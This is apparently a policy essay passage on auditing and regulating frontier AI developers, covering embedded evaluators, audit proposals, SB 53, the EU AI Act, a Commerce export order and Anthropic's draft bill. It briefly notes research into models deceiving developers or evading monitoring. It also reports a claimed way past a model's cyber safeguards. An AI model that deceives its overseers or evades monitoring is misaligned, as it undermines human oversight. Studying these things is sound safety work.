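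Random assignment works best with large numbers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor did not need the good will of any particular one. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few organisations are qualified to inspect them, so the same inspectors will keep returning to the same companies. AI developers could still pay for inspections through a common pool. National banks in the United States pay fees to fund the agency that examines them, but they don't choose their examiners. A second inspector could also repeat part of the first one's work.

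### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. They also miss how a company uses models internally and how well it monitors them. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, benefits if companies accept this argument, but it is sound. It also applies to weapons, because only someone inside the company can check which employees use a model without its safeguards.

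In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to give outside inspectors access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing so with METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

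| Inspector | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require cuts in set categories, and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm anything that Apollo learned only from staff | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
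| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records of a model from OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR publishes, though OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request cuts; its foundation's safety committee gets the full version |
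| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| UK and US government institutes | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards, if the developer agrees | The UK institute publishes results itself | Depends on agreements that are mostly unpublished |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't send its examiners home and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR can't make Anthropic keep its employees there or order the company to change its conduct. Still, METR's right to publish without a veto is a large improvement on the contracts OpenAI described in 2025.

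OpenAI's new terms are better than its old ones but fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of inspection exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems right both to welcome the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and to insist that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

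Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which only covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access when asked. The two also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating access for it while finishing its first report. That future access takes the place of fees as F in the inequality. Transluce has partly protected itself by keeping the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

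Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an inspector, since it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an inspector has a potential conflict of interest if the company it inspects might one day buy it.

Anthropic also partners with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it earns money when its clients adopt AI, so a report that frightened them would hurt its main business.

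Government institutes are publicly funded and don't need a developer's fees. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. But the institutes started out with voluntary agreements, and an institute that relies on a developer's consent has to stay on reasonable terms with that developer.

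### What METR found at Anthropic and what it could show

METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months when the company announced the new arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

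METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

A factor of two matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In August, the company's public Risk Report said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the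 company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given how uncertain the estimates are. The more serious problem is that the public report left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, and so understated how fast progress might be. Outsiders would not have known this without an inspector who had read both versions. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The findings may have influenced that decision, though the company was also revising its prospectus at the time.

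The public could not check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than in the arrangement it announced in October, which limits redactions to set categories. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Without those disclosures, readers might have thought that METR's conclusions rested on the benchmark scores alone.

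Anthropic said that the missing details could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, and a company worried about the pace of AI has a good reason to keep such details from its rivals. That reason is weaker for a parliamentary committee, which might leak the details but does not build AI models. After a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026)). Anthropic could let a second inspector see the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

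Until somebody re-checks the work, q is close to zero, and readers have to rely on METR's record. Part of that record is encouraging. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". An inspector anxious to please Anthropic would have left out at least some of these criticisms.

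Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR is not independent by the standards of accounting. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Friendship can make inspectors reluctant to criticise, much as fees can, and paying inspectors from a common pool would not remove their friendships.

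METR's published criticism is good evidence that its staff have not been captured in this way. In May and again in November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording, but it agreed that the models in question posed little risk of catastrophe, so neither verdict gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a product. METR has not yet faced the hardest test of its independence, which would be to find a profitable model too dangerous to sell. Such a finding would also test whether Anthropic would keep METR on.

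### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Many of these problems were foreseeable. In 2020, Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that developers should make claims that others can verify, and recommended work on ten ways to do this. Some were institutional, such as outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, and shared records of accidents. Others were technical, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Measuring computing power could help inspectors check a promise not to build something. For example, a company that claimed to have paused training large models could show an inspector that its chips were busy with other work.

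Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a detailed proposal for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a model can change within days of an inspection.

The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026 and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers near the leading edge. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information, take fewer statements on trust and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule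 out significant deception by the company.

METR's position at Anthropic appears to go beyond level 1, but its autumn assessment was far from able to rule out deception. METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline its requests.

Several of the proposal's rules would do for AI what the reforms did in Gujarat. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and auditors would disclose financial ties and wait a set period before moving to or from a developer. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors paid in new ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s.

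The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a conflict of interest, but the rules would also restrict those organisations. A more practical worry is that there may be too few qualified inspectors. Waiting periods would leave even fewer, because many people who understand leading models recently worked for a company that builds them.

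### Why weapons are harder to inspect

Most of the new inspectors are not studying weapons. OpenAI's four assessors are studying mainly whether models deceive, misbehave or evade monitoring, and METR's autumn work at Anthropic was about the speed of research. This work is indirectly relevant to weapons, but none of it measures how much a model would help somebody make a pathogen. Of Anthropic's inspectors, the best qualified to judge biological weapons is SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, but Anthropic gives all its evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

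Some of that difference may be justified. METR could publish its estimate of research speed without helping anyone do harm, while a list of the questions that got past a biological filter would help attackers. The inspector's own computers also become a target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation that held tested methods for evading weapons filters would need much better security than most nonprofits can afford.

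One partial solution is for outsiders to review the method without repeating the work. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders to review its method, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Reviewers could catch a badly designed test this way without producing a dangerous model themselves, but they would be less likely to catch falsified results.

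Nuclear weapons, and some biological and cyber threats, also involve classified knowledge, so the inspector needs a security clearance. Few people have both the clearance and the skill to test a leading model. Clearing more skilled testers would take time. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a facility clearance, a period that would have spanned several generations of models.

Only a government can grant these clearances, and the same government may want to buy the model. It has a reason to go easy on a supplier whose model it is eager to use, and it may be hard on a supplier it is in a dispute with. Its inspectors can therefore have a stake in the result even if they take no money from the developer. For example, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic drew in the nuclear agency that had helped build the company's filter, because Trump's order covered every federal agency.

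Inspectors would be more independent if the agency that clears and pays them were not the one that buys the models, and if they could send their full report to a legislative committee as well as to the executive. A foreign institute such as AISI has less of a stake in the Pentagon's purchases, but the United States is unlikely to let it examine what an American model does on a classified military network.

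Another technique, borrowed from arms control, could let a government laboratory test a developer's model without revealing the questions to the developer or getting a copy of the model. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on ways for inspectors to verify that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. They developed a device that measured the object's radiation but displayed only whether it had passed. Similarly, the laboratory could run its questions on the model inside a sealed system that released only the score. The public would still have to trust the people who wrote the questions, unless a second laboratory wrote its own set and got a similar score.

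## Finding who can compel or punish the developer

An inspector can show that a developer has broken a promise, but someone else has to make the developer stop or penalize it. Other dangerous industries have tried policing themselves, with mixed results.

### Industries that policed themselves

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American chemical companies' trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Safety frameworks at AI companies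 work in much the same way.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could follow about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict.

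Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise cleaner plants even if the programme had achieved nothing.

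King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike. But members may have looked dirtier in their data because they reported their emissions more fully than other companies, and the data don't cover emergency planning, which the programme may have improved. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002).

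Self-regulation worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It could embarrass a careless operator in front of its peers, but it also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

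The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. Rees's evidence is a case study without a comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules after 1979. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel to AI developers, because a customer could use their product to build a pathogen. Many voluntarily check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. But researchers who placed disguised test orders found that many suppliers filled orders they should have questioned. A supplier that asks questions pays for the staff time and may lose the customer. An attacker can also try several suppliers. If each independently caught 90 percent of dangerous orders,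 someone who tried five would still have a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting one through.

Self-regulation worked best where outsiders could see a failure and a regulator could punish it. King reaches a similar view from later research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, and adds that pressure from campaign groups can sometimes substitute for a regulator. AI has only a few leading developers, and a disaster at one would hurt them all, as in nuclear power. But they compete as hard as DNA suppliers do, and they mostly assess themselves, as the chemical companies did. Their promises will therefore probably need a regulator with the power to enforce them.

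### What the new laws require

Rost borrows a useful test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Somebody must be able to see what the company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company explain itself and to impose consequences. The first laws for the most capable AI models are much better at making companies' conduct visible than at providing for consequences.

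California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack largely by itself, when this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

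The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), so a voluntary promise becomes partly enforceable once the company publishes it. But the law largely lets the company decide what to promise, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by making its promise vaguer. It can also amend the framework, as long as it publishes its reasons.

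New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, so the state cannot have punished anyone under it yet. Illinois also passed a frontier model bill in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test the models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber abilities among the risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

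| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Known penalties by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None; not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None; power to fine began in August 2026 |

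The penalties are small compared with a large developer's current revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $128,000 a minute, so it earns California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, in about eight minutes. If skipping a required test let the company launch a week earlier and raised that week's revenue by 5 percent, it would gain about $65 million, and a single maximum penalty would not deter it even if discovery were certain. Several violations would cost more, and the bad publicity might cost more still, but the fine itself adds little to a large developer's reasons for keeping its word.

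At that quarter's rate, three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The EU would base a fine on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower because the company is growing so fast, but the fine would still be large enough to matter to its directors. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are something like the nuclear regulator's, although the Commission has not yet shown that it would use them against a leading American company.

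None of these laws would enforce a limit like the ones Anthropic placed on the Pentagon. The European law excludes AI used solely for military purposes, and the American ones concern catastrophic risk and contain little about what an armed force may do with a working model.

### Protecting the people who report a breach

A regulator with no inspectors inside a company depends on employees to tell it what happened. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed. Only the attorney general can enforce most of the law, but the law firm Steptoe notes that whistleblowers can bring their own retaliation claims. This helps because an employee doesn't have to persuade a busy state office to take up the case.

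The strongest whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a biological filter has been off for a month may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Federal law and the threat to state rules

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a safety law for the most capable models nor a general override of the state laws. President Trump had tried to discourage state regulation with an executive order on a national AI framework. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a March deadline under that order passed with states still waiting for clarity. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but the administration can challenge the statute in court or use federal funding to pressure the state.

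The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a draft in June and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the June draft as combining transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification with a three-year restriction on state rules. Such a bargain could improve on state law, because one demanding federal standard would cover every developer. It could also leave the public worse off if Congress removed the state rules and then underfunded the federal ones.

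Democrats won control of Congress in November. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they have stressed the need to regulate AI. A developer deciding whether to keep a restriction therefore has to consider penalties that do not exist yet. King's research suggests that a credible threat of regulation can discipline companies, but stops working once they conclude that the legislature will never act.

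### The order that switched off two models

The US government has already used a licence requirement to stop two models, without any new AI law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

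The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. Commerce had often used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Just Security explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

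Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns a list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. Commerce also had to treat sending a question to a model as receiving an export, although it had long said in published opinions that using software remotely was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a determined user can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

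A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal framework was at least plausible, and more plausible than the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused.

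In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The examples it had seen involved minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly every new release.

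Outsiders could not settle this without the test results. The state was right to overrule Anthropic if, as Sacks claimed, the company had kept selling a dangerous model after a credible warning. But if Anthropic was right, officials had shut down a widely used product over something competitors' products could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping Fable on sale, but the government was also in a bitter dispute with the company. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

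Commerce began to relent on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Bove, 2026). "Alignment" might mean that a model resists attempts to extract cyber weapons, or only that its developer has become more cooperative, so another company could not tell from the word what its own model would have to do.

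The episode shows that a government can stop a model on a company's own servers within hours, whatever the company's founders or trustees think. But the order came without a published standard for what made the model too dangerous, an independent finding that it was, or a test that Anthropic had to pass to restore it. These omissions matter as much to people who want strong restrictions as to the company, because an official who can ban a model without giving reasons can also lift the ban that way, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated to safety.

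Nationality was also a poor measure of the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred some of the foreign researchers best able to repair its safeguards. A rule designed for this purpose would state which abilities or safeguard failures justify a suspension, apply to every developer, and give the company a quick hearing before someone other than the official who issued the order.

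### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) sets out its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

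Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, the court would decide without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the model might harm the public if it stayed on sale. The draft also set no standards for evaluators, who could take payment from the developer and certify themselves. It would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

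The word "imminent" is a particular problem for biological weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill 10 million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but Commerce might never identify a plot that was about to succeed. The draft would work better against a model already attacking hospitals. For biological weapons, a law needs a trigger based on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

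Critics called the bill self-serving, and the timing supports them. Anthropic proposed it just after losing two products to a sudden order that the bill would have barred. But Anthropic also had a good reason to want a judge involved, because it had received unexplained orders. Congress could meet both concerns by letting Commerce suspend a model for a few days and requiring court approval to extend the ban. That would still allow a fast response to a stolen or malfunctioning model, while making it harder for officials to use an emergency to win a dispute with a supplier.

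Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of the company's existing policy ideas that left out some of what it ultimately wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a draft given to legislators shows what a company would settle for. This is a fair point because an opening offer tends to become the most that a legislature will demand. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

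In early December Amodei went further than Cimino in a public reply to a critic, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the text overrode state law too broadly. He promised to support compulsory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and powers to delay or block a model on safety grounds. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. He also defended the company's earlier lobbying as an attempt to get the strictest rules that could realistically pass.

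These are specific enough to check against the company's conduct. When a bill with those provisions reaches a vote, outsiders can see whether Anthropic endorses it, what amendments it asks for and whether its lobbyists say the same things in private. Supporting a strict law is a better signal than supporting a vague one, and the signal would be stronger if the law bound Anthropic more tightly than its rivals.

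### Licences and damages

A licence would reverse the order of events in June, because the developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before releasing it, instead of the government having to find the danger afterwards. The June version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill did not create such a licence. It relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

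Regulators can license software in large numbers, as they have with medical devices. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and Rost rates its accountability as strong because it can order recalls and withdraw approval. But most of those devices do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, and none used generative AI. Licensing a general model would require officials to judge abilities that the developer is still discovering. It would also favour companies rich enough to wait for approval, and give an administration another way to punish a developer it disliked. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals would reduce these dangers but not remove them.

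Liability, by contrast, makes a company pay after somebody has been harmed. Its advantage is that no official needs to know in advance which precaution is best. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so victims would have to rely mostly on older law, such as negligence. A developer's failure to follow its own framework would be useful evidence for them, but a developer that followed a weak framework might use that as a defence, much as King and Lenox warned that chemical companies could use their membership of Responsible Care.

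The threat of damages deters developers least when the disaster is largest. Imagine an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion, and victims with a 10 percent chance of proving that the attackers used its model. The developer could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so its expected liability is only 1 percent of the harm (0.1 × 1/10). It has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that costs more than 1 percent of the damage it would prevent. Compulsory insurance could help a little, since an insurer would charge a careless company more. A court could also award extra damages for a smaller accident that nearly became a catastrophe. But protection against engineered pathogens has to come mainly from rules that apply before a model is released. Liability suits ordinary cyberattacks better, because the losses are smaller, more frequent and often easier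 to trace.

### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to prevent harm by stopping the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. They allege five unlawful practices, including the pursuit of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself. As of mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

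The law suits the plaintiffs because it lets a court order a company to stop before a catastrophe happens. But they must show that they have lost money or property themselves, which is hard when the main harm is still in the future. A judge would also have to decide what counts as an advanced model and who would check that work on it had stopped. Courts are usually reluctant to settle national policy on a whole industry, particularly when Congress is about to debate it. If the case survives long enough, the plaintiffs may well lose on the main request and still obtain internal documents that outsiders have never seen.

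Much of the complaint's evidence consists of the executives' own warnings. It argues that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable", which is a reasonable challenge to people who say their product might kill everyone. But if candour about danger becomes the best evidence against a company, its lawyers will advise it to say less, and the developers that warned the public least will be the hardest to sue. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every developer to publish results from the same tests, so that a company's legal risk depended on what its models can do rather than on how frankly its chief executive talks about them.

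## Comparing the developer with the alternatives

If the nonprofits won their suit, five American companies would have to stop building frontier models while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral carried on. Safety-focused developers defend their own work with a similar comparison. They argue that somebody will build dangerous AI, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among the builders. The argument has five premises:

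1. Somebody will build dangerous AI whether or not this developer does.
2. A careful builder makes the outcome safer.
3. The builder has to be at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models, to have influence.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race by more than its care helps.
5. It stays careful under pressure.

The argument needs all five. A careful and influential company could still do harm overall if it made every rival hurry.

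### The case for building first

Anthropic relied on the first premise when it dropped its commitment to pause. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes Jared Kaplan's explanation that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such competitors exist, and anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does about as well on simulated networks as a model that Anthropic restricts.

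Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not dispute that there is a race. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has a greater responsibility "to do everything in your power to change the circumstances".

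The companies can reply that they have started to. In September 2026 the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. But the call commits them to little until they support a particular law. Each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, which is a good reason not to stop alone. But a great deal would change if they all withdrew, so this gives no company a reason to oppose a rule that would stop all of them.

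In support of the second premise, Anthropic says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). That may well be true, but its filters protect people only from its own models. If a plotter can choose between two equally capable models, one that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and one that blocks half, the plotter will use the second, and the first model's filter will make no difference. Once rivals have caught up, a careful developer has to make the world safer in other ways, such as helping defenders repair software early, as Project Glasswing did, or showing other companies that a safeguard is affordable.

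The benefit of having a careful company also depends on who would replace it. If Anthropic closed, most of its customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google, which the AI Safety Index grades slightly lower, rather than to xAI or DeepSeek, which it gives failing grades. Comparing Anthropic with the worst developer therefore overstates the benefit.

The third premise is true of some kinds of research. Nobody could have learned what Mythos Preview could do to real software without having the model. But METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have both influenced the debate without building such a model. Anthropic's defenders can answer that these inspectors depend on developers to invite them, and that a developer that cares about safety is more likely to do so. That is a good answer for now, but it would be much weaker if the law gave inspectors access to every developer.

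### What a race does to a careful team

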